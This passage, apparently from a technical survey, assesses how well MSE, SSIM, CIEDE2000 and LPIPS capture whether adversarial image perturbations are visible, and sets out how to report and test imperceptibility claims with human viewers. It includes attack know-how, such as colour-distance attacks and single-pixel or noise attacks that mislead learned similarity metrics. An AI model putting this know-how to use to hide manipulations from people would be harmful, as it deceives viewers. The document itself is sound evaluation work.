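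The sum doesn't square the changes either, so, like the mean absolute difference, it gives too little weight to strong changes confined to a few pixels. Reporting the largest value of |δᵢ| × Sen(xᵢ) alongside the sum would help, though this too is an illustration, not an established measure.

Luo's attack scored lowest in its own evaluation, averaging 44.8 on one of the two datasets, against 58.2 to 80.3 for three other attacks. This is weak evidence that the measure tracks visibility, because the attack chooses pixels by their sensitivity and so ought to score low on a measure built from sensitivity. Luo and colleagues say the ranking also matches how the pictures look, but they show only a few pictures and don't report a test with viewers.

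Guo, Bao and colleagues conclude that attacks with an L-infinity limit are less perceptible than attacks with an L1 or L2 limit, partly because their PSD is lower. But in their own results, the L-infinity version of PGD had the highest PSD of the three versions for nine of the ten models. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, for example, PSD was 59.1 for L-infinity, 22.7 for L2 and 2.9 for L1. The L-infinity attack also made larger changes there, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of limit hides changes better.

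*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) miscopies the PSD formula, using the pixel's value where the change to the pixel should be. Taken literally, this version would give an unchanged image a score above zero.

### What local weighting misses

A clean edge has a high standard deviation but no texture to hide a change. Suppose a wall with a value of 180 meets a shadow with a value of 60 along a straight vertical line, and a pixel on the wall beside the line becomes 8 steps brighter. The standard deviation of its neighbourhood is 56.6 steps, so the change scores 0.14 on Luo's measure, lower than the 0.24 for gravel, even though the pixel breaks an otherwise perfect line.

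Croce and Hein built their map to avoid this. They show a picture in which changes along horizontal and vertical edges are easy to spot, even where the new colour resembles some neighbouring pixels. The three wall pixels in the column beside the shadow are equal, so the vertical standard deviation there is zero and the map allows no change. This protection works only for edges that line up with the pixel grid. If the shadow fell diagonally, both the row and the column would cross the edge, and the 8-step change would need a κ of only 0.09, less than it needs in gravel.

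Many older models of visibility have the same problem. The map that Fernandez uses estimates masking from the gradient, which measures how steeply brightness changes at a pixel. Its masking term allows a change of about 0.6 steps where the gradient is 10 and about 11 steps where it is 100, so it also allows large changes at clean edges, where the gradient is steep. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Face Recognition System* (2022) describes how later models split masking into separate parts for edges and texture.

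Researchers don't fully agree about how well edges hide changes. Zhang and colleagues write that contours, like texture, can hide a lot of change, and their attack permits sharp changes across an edge. This may be compatible with Croce and Hein's findings. For example, slightly brightening a whole wall up to the edge of a shadow leaves that edge intact, whereas brightening scattered pixels beside it makes it ragged. A score that treats each pixel separately can't distinguish these two changes.

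The same limitation applies in textured areas. Croce and Hein ran two attacks with the same map and the same κ, and one attack's changes were more visible. They say this was probably because that attack always used its full allowance of pixels and sometimes pushed neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. Lowering κ from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 made its changes less visible, but the attack failed more often.

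The length of a change also affects its visibility. *BBAND Index* (2020) measures banding, the false contours that appear in smooth areas such as skies when a picture has too few brightness levels. It gives long contours more weight than short ones because an earlier study with viewers found that length affects how visible they are. A sum over pixels gives the same result for a hundred scattered pixels as for a hundred-pixel line if the change and local variation at each pixel are the same.

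A neighbourhood of 3 by 3 pixels is also very small in a modern photograph. Leaves 20 pixels wide look like texture to a person, but most 3 by 3 neighbourhoods inside them are nearly flat. Shrinking the photograph until each leaf is two pixels wide makes the same foliage count as strong texture. The standard deviation also can't distinguish sensor noise from scenery, so a grainy photograph of a plain wall is rated as better at hiding changes than a clean one.

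Finally, the formulas don't account for where people look. *Learning to Observe* (2019) notes that attention affects how sensitive people are to distortions, particularly local ones. An animal's eyes contain a lot of contrast, so the formulas give less weight to changes there. Yet in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, people noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones.

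## Structural, colour and learned measures

Papers on adversarial images often report other scores alongside the mean squared perturbation. Three common ones, SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS, were designed to agree better with human vision. SSIM compares small windows of the two pictures, CIEDE2000 compares colours roughly as people perceive them, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from each picture. But all three are usually averaged or summed over the whole picture, so a change to a few pixels can still have little effect on the score.

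### How SSIM works

The structural similarity index, SSIM, starts with a small window, often 11 by 11 pixels, at the same place in both pictures. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give its usual formula as a product of two factors:

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] × [(2c + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the clean values in the window, μ′ and σ′² are those of the adversarial values, and c is the covariance between the two sets. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the denominators away from zero. They are the squares of 0.01 and 0.03 times the pixel range, or 0.0001 and 0.0009 on the 0 to 1 scale.

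Identical windows score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1. The window slides across the picture one pixel at a time, and the scores at all positions form an SSIM map. Papers normally report the average of that map. Some programs convert colour pictures to grey first, while others score each colour channel and average the results.

Hameed and György also rewrite each factor as one minus a normalised squared error. In terms of the perturbation δ inside the window, the factors are

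brightness factor = 1 − (mean of δ)² / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

pattern factor = 1 − (variance of δ) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

The two numerators add up to the mean squared change in the window. SSIM therefore splits the quantity that MSE measures into an even shift in brightness and a change in pattern, then divides each part by a number that depends on the pictures. A brightness shift counts for less in a bright window, and a pattern change counts for less in a window that already has high contrast. The second effect is a simple form of contrast masking.

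The following changes all have a PSNR of 30.1 dB. The sky and gravel have the same local variation as the patches in the previous section, and every pixel in a window has equal weight.

| Change | Average SSIM | Lowest SSIM in any window |
|---|---|---|
| Light grey picture (180) becomes 8 steps brighter | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Random 8-step grain in gravel | about 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Random 8-step grain in a clear sky | about 0.48 | about 0.48 |
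| 7 by 7 black square turns white, 224 by 224 black picture | 0.994 | 0.00 |
| One black pixel turns white near the middle of a 32 by 32 black picture | 0.76 | 0.06 |

SSIM distinguishes the smooth brightening from the grain, and the grain in the sky from the grain in gravel, which MSE can't do. But SSIM averaged over the whole image rates the white square as a smaller change than the grain in gravel.

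SSIM can be seriously wrong if a program sets the constants C₁ and C₂ for the wrong pixel range. Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the program assumes a range of 255. C₁ is then about 6.5 and C₂ about 58.5, far larger than any mean or variance in the images. An entirely black image and an entirely white one would get an SSIM of 0.87 instead of almost 0.

### Why the average SSIM also misses a few pixels

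An 11 by 11 window fits into a 224 by 224 picture at 214 × 214 = 45,796 positions. A 7 by 7 square away from the edges overlaps the window at 17 × 17 = 289 of them. The other 45,507 windows are unchanged and score exactly 1. Even if all 289 windows scored −1, the average would be

(45,507 − 289) / 45,796 = 0.987

No change inside the square can bring the average SSIM below that. For the white square on black, the affected windows score close to 0, which gives the average of 0.994 in the table.

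Average SSIM depends on the size of the picture even when MSE stays the same. It is 0.76 for the white pixel in the 32 by 32 picture, 0.994 for the 7 by 7 square, and at least 0.997 for the 32 by 32 square in a 1024 by 1024 picture. This is because the window stays 11 pixels wide, so it covers a smaller share of a larger picture. A change at the border has even less effect, because a corner pixel falls inside only one window unless the program pads the edges.

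The remedy is to look at the SSIM map, or at least to report its lowest value. For the white square, the map shows a small patch of very low scores. The lowest value alone is harder to interpret, because 0.48 could come from 8-step grain all over a sky or from a single pixel in a flat area that became nearly 90 steps brighter. The map distinguishes the two, since the grain lowers the score of every window, while the pixel lowers the scores of at most 121 windows.

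Like MSE, even the map can't distinguish an added dot from a removed one, because swapping the two pictures leaves the formula unchanged.

### How well SSIM matches what people see

Hameed and György show a handwritten 3 with two adversarial versions. Both versions have a PSNR of about 20.4 dB, and their largest changes are almost equal. The first has an SSIM of 0.39 and is almost unrecognisable, while the second has an SSIM of 0.58 and is still easy to read. This is a good example of what SSIM can add, though they picked the digit and judged it themselves. They made the second version by starting from the first and raising its SSIM, so the higher score was expected and only the improvement in appearance is informative.

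They also used SSIM to search for the most damaged pictures in a large set. Among the digits altered by an earlier attack, those with the lowest SSIM were no longer recognisable. Sorting pictures by SSIM is useful even without a reliable threshold, because a person can then inspect those with the lowest scores.

Sharif and colleagues show that SSIM can be higher for pictures of different subjects than for a picture and a noisy copy of it. Two pictures of different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, and a pair in which they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig scores 0.95. Adding uniform noise to the original pictures gives lower scores, 0.77 for the animal and 0.87 for the actor. The 0.95 is probably high partly because a face swap leaves much of the picture unchanged.

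A picture of a horse that a classifier labelled as a truck after a slight rotation or shift has an SSIM of only 0.36. SSIM compares pixels at matching positions, so it penalises a small movement of the whole picture much as MSE does. In the laboratory study by Fezza and colleagues, SSIM ranked pictures with dense noise slightly less accurately than PSNR did.

### Colour distance

SSIM and MSE both treat a step in the blue channel like a step in the green one. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) shows why this can mislead. Zhao and colleagues took a small patch of saturated green (red 15, green 240, blue 15) and added random noise of up to 15 steps in either direction to the green channel of one copy, and identical noise to the blue channel of another. Both copies have a PSNR of about 34 dB, but they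 report that the noise is visible in the green channel and imperceptible in the blue.

Most of the difference comes from brightness. In the standard colour space CIELAB, lightness (L*) runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Lowering the green value of this patch from 240 to 225 lowers L* by about 4.7, while raising the blue value from 15 to 30 raises it by only about 0.03.

CIEDE2000 is a formula from the International Commission on Illumination for the perceived difference between two colours. The calculation for one pixel has these steps:

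1. Convert the red, green and blue values of both pixels to CIELAB, which separates lightness from two colour axes, green to red and blue to yellow.
2. Convert the two colour axes to chroma, which is how strong the colour is, and hue, which is whether it is red, yellow, green and so on.
3. Take the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, written ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′.
4. Divide each difference by a weight and combine the results:

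ΔE = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T × (ΔC′/S_C) × (ΔH′/S_H) ]

The weights S_L, S_C and S_H and the factor R_T depend on the colours and come from large studies with people. S_C is large for strong colours, so a given chroma difference counts for less in a vivid green than in a pale grey. The full formula has three more constants, which are normally 1.

### What happens when an attack minimises colour distance

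Zhao and colleagues combine the pixel differences into one score, the square root of the sum of all the squared ΔE values. They built two attacks that keep this score low, PerC-C&W and PerC-AL, and compared them with two attacks that keep L2 low. One was C&W, the L2 attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and the other was a faster method called DDN. All four made InceptionV3 give a chosen wrong label for 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. With the largest computing budget, the averages were:

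| Attack | What it minimises | L2 (0 to 1 scale) | Largest change, in steps | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | L2 | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| PerC-C&W | Colour distance | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |
| DDN | L2 | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 |
| PerC-AL | Colour distance | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 |

The L2 column and the largest-change column must be on different scales, because a perturbation's L2 length is never smaller than its largest single change.

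PerC-AL's colour distance was roughly half of DDN's, but its MSE, judging by the average L2, was about 90% higher. The two measures therefore rank the attacks in opposite orders. PerC-AL minimises colour distance, so its low value is expected and doesn't prove that the changes are harder to see. Zhao and colleagues judged visibility by looking at example pictures.

They say the visible difference may not be great when perturbations are small, as they are in the table. They expect colour distance to matter more when an attack has to make the model confidently wrong, which takes larger changes. In their strictest test of this kind, the colour distance averaged about 240 for C&W and DDN, 136 for PerC-C&W and 115 for PerC-AL. They also say that neither approach works well in smooth areas with weak colour, which would include a grey sky.

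CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with its original colour, so averaging the score over the picture gives little weight to a local change. A pixel that goes from black to white has a ΔE of 100. If 49 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture change this way, as in the white square, the average ΔE is only 0.1. Making every pixel of a plain grey picture (value 180) lighter or darker by 8 steps gives an average of about 2.2, more than 20 times as much, although the PSNR is the same.

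Zhao and colleagues' score handles this better because it squares the differences first, giving 700 for the white square and about 490 for the grey picture. But a single pixel going from black to white would score only 100, less than the average of 112 for DDN's changes. The largest ΔE in the picture, or a map of ΔE, would reveal the pixel, but neither would show whether its new colour stands out from the pixels around it. Zhao and colleagues partly address this with a version of PerC-AL that also gives less weight to changes in textured areas.

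*Anti-I2V*, the 2026 paper that makes some of its changes in CIELAB, argues that SSIM as well as PSNR makes them look more noticeable than they are. Its comparison with five other methods also includes LPIPS:

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is more similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS (−) | 33.7 dB | 0.86 | 0.192 |
| VGMShield | 33.2 dB | 0.84 | 0.191 |
| AdvDM | 32.6 dB | 0.84 | 0.205 |
| SDS (+) | 32.5 dB | 0.84 | 0.206 |
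| Anti-I2V | 32.2 dB | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| MIST | 31.4 dB | 0.82 | 0.271 |

Anti-I2V ranks fifth on PSNR, last on SSIM and third on LPIPS, so its standing depends heavily on the measure. The LPIPS result is consistent with the paper's argument but can't confirm it. A colour distance such as CIEDE2000, which the table doesn't include, would test the argument more directly but wouldn't replace tests with viewers. The method also changes the image's coarse patterns, which complicates the interpretation because it can alter lightness as well as colour.

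### How LPIPS works

LPIPS, the learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both pictures through a neural network trained to classify images. The network processes a picture in layers. At each position in a layer it produces a list of numbers, called activations, that respond to features such as edges, textures or parts of objects. LPIPS compares those lists:

1. At each position in several layers, scale the list of activations to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters.
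2. Multiply each activation by a learned weight.
3. Take the squared distance between the lists for the clean and adversarial pictures.
4. Average over all the positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

The original 2018 version fitted the weights to people's judgments about which of two distorted patches looked more like a reference. A score of zero means the activations are identical, and higher scores mean the pictures are less alike.

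*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a version of LPIPS that omits the learned weights and takes the square root at the end. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula with weights and no root. All else being equal, a score of 0.5 with the root would be 0.25 without it. The choice of network also changes the score, so an LPIPS score reported without its version and network is as ambiguous as an MSE reported without its scale.

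The averaging in step 4 reduces the effect of local changes, but much less in the later layers than in the first. For a 224 by 224 picture, the first layer of AlexNet has 55 by 55 positions, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. The 7 by 7 white square can affect at most 25 of these 3,025 positions. The squared distance between two scaled lists is at most 2 here, because no activations are negative. Without learned weights or the root, the first layer can therefore add at most 0.017 to the score.

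The last layer that LPIPS uses has 13 by 13 positions, each covering a patch up to 163 pixels wide. A square near the middle of the picture falls inside the patches of roughly 100 of the 169 positions. LPIPS can therefore respond strongly to a local change, but whether it does depends on which features the network learned.

### Testing LPIPS against viewers

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS with participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform. In each trial, participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another picture for a second. They said whether the two pictures were the same or different. In most trials, one picture was a photograph and the other was an adversarial version of it.

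The adversarial images came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two attacks limited the L2 length or the largest change, one altered the data that JPEG files store, one moved pixels slightly, one shifted colours, and two limited the LPIPS distance itself. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They also saw some identical pairs and called only 4.1% of them different, so few of the "different" answers were likely to be guesses.

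For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. L2 did worse than even LPIPS calculated with an untrained network. This is useful evidence for LPIPS because the seven attacks make very different kinds of change, whereas MSE has done well mainly when all the changes are dense noise.

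However, the 0.94 correlation is for averages over many pictures, which remove most of the variation between them, so LPIPS could rank the attacks correctly and still be wrong about a particular photograph. The wide range of strengths also makes a high correlation easier to reach, as it did in the study by Fezza and colleagues. AlexNet was the best of several networks on the same data, which slightly inflates its figure, although the original 2018 work also found AlexNet best.

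None of the seven attacks changed only a few pixels, so the study doesn't show how LPIPS performs on sparse changes. The quick display also makes faint changes easier to miss than a side-by-side comparison with unlimited time would.

### Misleading a learned measure

LPIPS uses a neural network, so an attacker can target it as they would a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily this works, using sets made up of a 64 by 64 pixel reference image and two distorted versions of it. Five people had already said which version looked more like the reference, and Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 sets on which all five agreed.

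Before any attack, LPIPS with AlexNet matched the viewers' choice on 92.4% of the sets, compared with 80.8% for SSIM and 79.7% for L2. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the version that people preferred until the measure ranked it less similar than the other. They tried faint dense noise, made with PGD, and a change to a single pixel. The table counts only the sets that the measure had ranked correctly before the attack.

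| Measure | Rankings reversed by faint dense noise | Rankings reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

DISTS is another learned measure, designed to be less sensitive to small shifts and differences in texture. It withstood the dense noise about as well as L2 did but was far easier to mislead by changing one pixel, so a measure that resists one kind of change doesn't necessarily resist another.

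The noise was very faint, with a limit of 0.03 on the −1 to 1 scale (about 4 steps) and an average RMS of 1.3 steps for LPIPS with AlexNet. Ghildyal and Liu also consider the one-pixel changes imperceptible, but this is less certain because a bright dot in a 64 by 64 picture can be easy to see. Even so, a single dot would seldom make people prefer a version that all five had rejected, so most of the reversals are probably errors by the measures.

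These results don't mean that LPIPS usually overreacts to a stray pixel, because the attack searched for the pixel and colour that would do the most damage, and an attack on a classifier need not choose the same ones. All of these errors also make a change seem larger than it is. A score that is too low would be worse for someone checking a claim that nobody can see a change, since it would support a false claim. An attack that keeps LPIPS low while it fools a classifier could in principle find visible changes with low scores. Two of the seven attacks in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues worked this way, and LPIPS still matched viewers' judgements well across the whole set.

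A second learned measure is not a fully independent check. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 pictures that misled LPIPS with AlexNet by moving pixels slightly, then added noise aimed at the same measure. The resulting pictures also reversed 43% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, which the attack had not used. They reversed 26% for SSIM and 12% for L2. Ghildyal and Liu's earlier version of LPIPS with AlexNet, built to ignore misalignments that people don't notice, was wrong on 13%.

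Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to make LPIPS more robust to attacks. They first showed that changes of at most 0.05 per value could push LPIPS above 0.5 for nearly all the test photographs. They then fitted new weights on examples that included attacks. The new measure, R-LPIPS, gave the same altered photographs much lower scores, which stayed well below 0.5 even for attacks that targeted R-LPIPS.

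The lower scores are better only if people cannot see the changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues call the changes nearly imperceptible. But if the photographs use the 0 to 1 scale, 0.05 is almost 13 steps, and the PSNR could be as low as 26.0 dB. Participants in the bird study by Redgrave and Czajka spotted most changes of up to 8 steps. Some of the high LPIPS scores may therefore have been right, and R-LPIPS may understate a visible change. The cut-off of 0.5 is also doubtful, because Ghazanfari and colleagues take it from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose formula has a square root that theirs lacks.

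Attacks lowered agreement with viewers' choices less for R-LPIPS than for ordinary LPIPS. For distortions made by neural networks, an 8/255 attack on one of the two distorted pictures lowered the agreement score from 83.5% to 68.4% for ordinary LPIPS and from 83.0% to 74.8% for R-LPIPS.

### The measures compared

The table describes how each score behaves for four kinds of change. "Viewers" means researchers compared the score with people's responses. "By eye" means they measured the score on real pictures but judged the appearance themselves. "Reasoned" means the entry follows from how the measure works and still needs testing.

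| Measure | Dense noise | A few pixels | Colour shift | Slight rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE or PSNR | Follows ratings over a wide range (measured, viewers) | Understates the change (measured, viewers) | Barely follows ratings of how real a picture looks (measured, viewers) | Overstates the change (measured, by eye) |
| Average SSIM | Follows ratings over a wide range (measured, viewers) | Understates the change in large pictures (reasoned) | Treats the three channels alike, or misses changes that leave the grey version the same (reasoned) | Overstates the change (measured, by eye) |
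| Lowest SSIM in any window | Falls sharply if the picture has flat areas (reasoned) | Reveals a strong change on a flat background (reasoned) | Has the same weakness as average SSIM (reasoned) | Overstates the change (measured, by eye) |
| Average CIEDE2000 | Allows for colour but not for pattern (reasoned) | Understates the change (reasoned) | Allows for which colour changed (measured, by eye) | Overstates the change near edges (reasoned) |
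| LPIPS with AlexNet | Follows viewers on average (measured, viewers) | Can overstate a pixel chosen to mislead it (measured, by eye) | Follows viewers on average, in a test that pooled several attacks (measured, viewers) | Probably overstates the change less than MSE does (reasoned) |

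## Reporting and judging a claim of imperceptibility

Several of these measures together can support a modest claim about a perturbation, and a test with viewers can support the claim that people don't see it. Someone reporting an attack can work through these steps:

1. State the pixel scale, what n counts, whether the figure is a mean square or its root, and the picture size. Compute everything from the saved 8-bit files.
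2. Say which pictures the averages include, especially if the attack failed on some or left them unchanged.
3. Give the median, the worst 5% and the single worst picture as well as the mean.
4. Add a statistic that responds to concentrated changes, such as the largest change or the highest mean square in a small window.
5. Add one perceptual measure that suits the kind of change, and choose it before seeing the results.
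6. Compute the same measures for harmless edits of the same pictures.
7. Look at the worst pictures at the size at which people will see them.
8. Test with people if the claim is about people.

Inspecting pictures takes little work if it is limited to the 20 worst by each of mean square, window and the perceptual measure, which is at most 60 pictures from a test set of 1,000. All three lists are needed because each measure misses changes that another catches. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* also displays each perturbation multiplied by five on a grey background. This display shows where to look, but a change counts only if it is visible in the picture itself.

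### Comparing with harmless edits

Most readers have no idea whether an LPIPS of 0.067 is large. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, the August 2026 paper that makes no claim of invisibility, helps them by giving the same scores for two ordinary edits:

| Change | Average LPIPS (lower is more similar) | Average SSIM (higher is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG re-encoding at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
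| Adversarial perturbation, at most 8 steps | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The paper describes the perturbation as comparable to the crop on LPIPS and less severe on SSIM. The SSIM comparison is weak evidence because cropping and resizing shifts the picture's contents slightly, which SSIM penalises heavily. JPEG compression is a fairer comparison because it leaves the contents in place, and the perturbation's LPIPS is about 11 times that of the JPEG version.

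The paper also gives the worst scores, which are much less reassuring than the averages. The highest LPIPS is 0.385, and each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset has a picture that scores at least 0.226, three times the crop's average. The paper gives only averages for the harmless edits, so a reader can't tell whether the crop also scores badly on its worst pictures.

Two other practices in this paper are worth copying. It reports that 6.1% of the 120,000 saved outputs were identical to the clean pictures, and it excludes those outputs when averaging the largest change. It also releases a sample of 300 items with the clean and adversarial pictures, so readers can look for themselves.

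For dense noise, I expect the most informative control to be random noise with the same mean square, which differs from the perturbation only in its pattern. JPEG versions at decreasing quality are also useful, if someone checks that they look fine. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) compares its attacks with JPEG compression, blur and noise. JPEG had lower LPIPS values even though it introduced significant artefacts, so a perturbation that scores as well as a JPEG version may still be visible.

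### Similar scores, different words

Demchenko and colleagues call their adversarial images imperceptible, while *RAID* avoids the word for images with similar or better LPIPS scores:

| Images | Largest change | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 8 steps | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| RAID | 16 steps | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| RAID | 32 steps | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Demchenko and colleagues, first attack | 3 steps | about 0.24 | about 0.96 |
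| Demchenko and colleagues, second attack | 3 steps | about 0.38 | about 0.96 |

Ricker and Fischer worked on both papers, so the difference in wording isn't simply a disagreement between research groups. The changes of at most 3 steps may well be harder to see, since their PSNR is at least 38.6 dB. Their high LPIPS may be partly an artefact, because the second attack uses LPIPS in its objective and attacks can cause errors in the network behind that measure. But Demchenko and colleagues assess imperceptibility with LPIPS and SSIM, which give opposite results here. They describe the first attack as "reasonably imperceptible" and the second as more apparent, which is more careful than the unqualified claim in their abstract.

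RAID uses safer wording and reports a standard deviation for each average. At 8 steps, the LPIPS standard deviation is 0.07, nearly as large as the average of 0.09, so the scores vary a lot between pictures. Percentiles would be more useful, because a standard deviation doesn't show how bad the worst pictures are.

### The cost of many measures

The October 2026 paper on Pareto-improving attacks reports nine measures. The stated reason is that individual measures can disagree on adversarial images. The table shows an example from its results, with four of the nine measures for three of the seven standard attacks tested, all limited to 16 steps. NIQE scores how natural a picture looks without comparing it to the original, and FID compares whole collections of pictures. Lower is better for both.

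| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 28.6 dB | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 26.9 dB | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| OPS | 96% | 26.2 dB | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

OPS has the best NIQE score of all seven attacks, but it ranks last on five of the other eight measures. A paper that reported only NIQE could present OPS as the least visible attack.

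Any comparison of how visible two attacks are should hold the success rate constant. PGD appears least visible on most measures at this limit, but it succeeds on only about a third of attempts. When the limits for stronger attacks were lowered until they also succeeded 32% of the time, those attacks scored better than PGD.

Reporting more measures also lets authors emphasise whichever one makes their method look best. Suppose a new attack and an older one are equally visible, and each of nine measures independently has an even chance of favouring either. The chance that at least one measure favours the new attack is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 99.8%. Real measures are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but authors will usually have a favourable result to report in the abstract.

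Quality measures may disagree most about faint changes, which are the ones that matter here. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, compressed 70 pictures at 20 closely spaced levels and compared the scores from 36 measures. The measures disagreed more as the levels got closer together. The researchers spaced the levels using a computed measure rather than viewers' judgments, so their results show that the measures conflict but not which is right.

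Tuning is a subtler form of the same problem. The method in the October 2026 paper has a setting that trades attack strength against image quality. For each attack, the setting was chosen to give the best quality scores on the same 1,000 pictures used for the final results. With one setting and 1,000 pictures, this probably inflates the gains only slightly. The larger concern is that the setting was chosen to improve these scores, so good scores are weaker evidence that people see less of the change. The paper acknowledges that its measures are not human judgment and calls studies with people the natural next step.

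A sensible compromise is to name one main measure in advance, tune on separate pictures, and report every other computed measure in an appendix, including those with unfavourable results. The main measure should match the attack's likely weakness, for example a window statistic for sparse changes or a colour distance for recolouring.

### Choosing a viewing test

Each meaning of "imperceptible" needs its own test:

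| Test | What viewers do | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the content | Say what a single picture shows | People still recognise the content |
| Labelling a picture alone | Say whether a single picture looks altered | People don't notice the change without the original |
| Spotting the altered picture | Pick it out from two or three pictures | People can't tell the versions apart side by side |
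| Rating a pair | Rate the difference between the clean and adversarial images | The difference is slight or invisible next to the original |

The right test for a claim about casual viewers is to have people judge whether each picture has been altered without seeing the original beside it. The test must include clean pictures, because people also flag unaltered ones. These must come from the same collection as the adversarial images, so that old, low-resolution photographs aren't flagged just because they look odd. Fazlija and colleagues allow only a small gap between the average ratings of clean and adversarial images. They separately require that people still give the adversarial image the same label, so an image can meet one condition and fail the other.

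Their protocol also screens participants with five colour-vision plates and a comprehension check, and its recruitment text avoids hinting at the study's purpose. Such hints change which claim the study tests. For example, the viewers in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* knew they were looking for perturbations, so they resembled inspectors more than casual viewers.

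Spotting the altered picture tests the strictest claim, but the score means nothing without the rate expected from guessing. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, volunteers chose among three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They scored 35% in the condition that the paper treats as imperceptible and 88.3% when the limit was 16 steps. If people either see the change or guess blindly, the share of trials in which they see it is

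seen = (correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives about 2.5% and 82%.

Compression researchers often use a threshold called the just-noticeable difference (JND). Jenadeleh and colleagues define one JND as the lowest level of distortion that observers have a 50% chance of perceiving. By the formula above, observers at that level would answer correctly 75% of the time with two choices and 67% with three. People see a change just below one JND almost half the time, so one JND is a generous threshold for calling a change "imperceptible".

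A score near chance can also come from a study that is too small. If 20 viewers judge one pair each and 12 are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true score runs from about 36% to 81%. This result is consistent with guessing, but also with viewers seeing the change in more than 60% of trials. With 520 correct out of 1,000 independent trials, the upper limit is about 55%, so viewers saw the change in at most about 10% of trials. Answers from the same viewer are not fully independent, which widens the interval.

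Averaging scores over pictures can hide changes that people noticed in some of them. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of product pictures and interprets a score near 0.5 as a sign that they couldn't tell the versions apart. But the average could also be 0.5 if people spotted the change in some pairs and consistently chose the wrong picture in others. Scores for each pair would show whether this happened.

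### Why the viewing conditions matter

Whether people can see a change can depend on the viewing conditions. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes how the JPEG AIC-3 standard makes subtle distortions easier to see in tests of high-quality compression. The standard enlarges the pictures twofold, doubles the difference between the original and the distorted version, and alternates the two ten times a second. Viewers pick the picture that flickers more or answer "Not sure".

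These methods are good for ranking faint changes, but the results don't transfer directly to ordinary viewing. Doubling the difference alone lowers PSNR by 6 dB. Flicker without the other two changes is a demanding test of the actual files. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 29170-2, that uses flicker to classify compressed pictures as visually lossless or lossy. Passing such a test strongly supports a claim that a perturbation is imperceptible, but one that fails may still go unnoticed on a web page.

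A report that claims a change is imperceptible should state the display, viewing distance, zoom and viewing time. Distance and zoom determine how large each pixel appears. The display affects how well dark areas show up, and a phone that shrinks a picture to fit its screen may average out the perturbation. With a minute instead of a second, a viewer can search areas they would otherwise not look at, such as a clear sky. Online studies can't control all of these conditions, but they can record the device and show pictures at their actual pixel size.

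### Auditing a mean PSNR of 37 dB

Suppose a paper on colour images of 224 by 224 pixels states, "Our perturbations are imperceptible, with a mean PSNR of 37 dB over 1,000 images," and gives no other evidence. For a single image, a PSNR of 37 dB means an RMS perturbation of 3.6 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

The figure is below even the threshold set by an old rule of thumb. *Wavelet Based Image Coding Schemes* (2012), a survey of compression methods, repeats the common view that two pictures are virtually indistinguishable at 40 dB or more. That rule is unreliable for adversarial images, since viewers have noticed some perturbations above 40 dB.

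A reviewer could ask for the following:

| Request | Possible answer | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | n counts pixels, not values | The PSNR per value is 41.8 dB, so the change is smaller than it seemed |
| The pictures included | 10% were unchanged, and the software recorded them as 100 dB | The altered pictures average only 30 dB |
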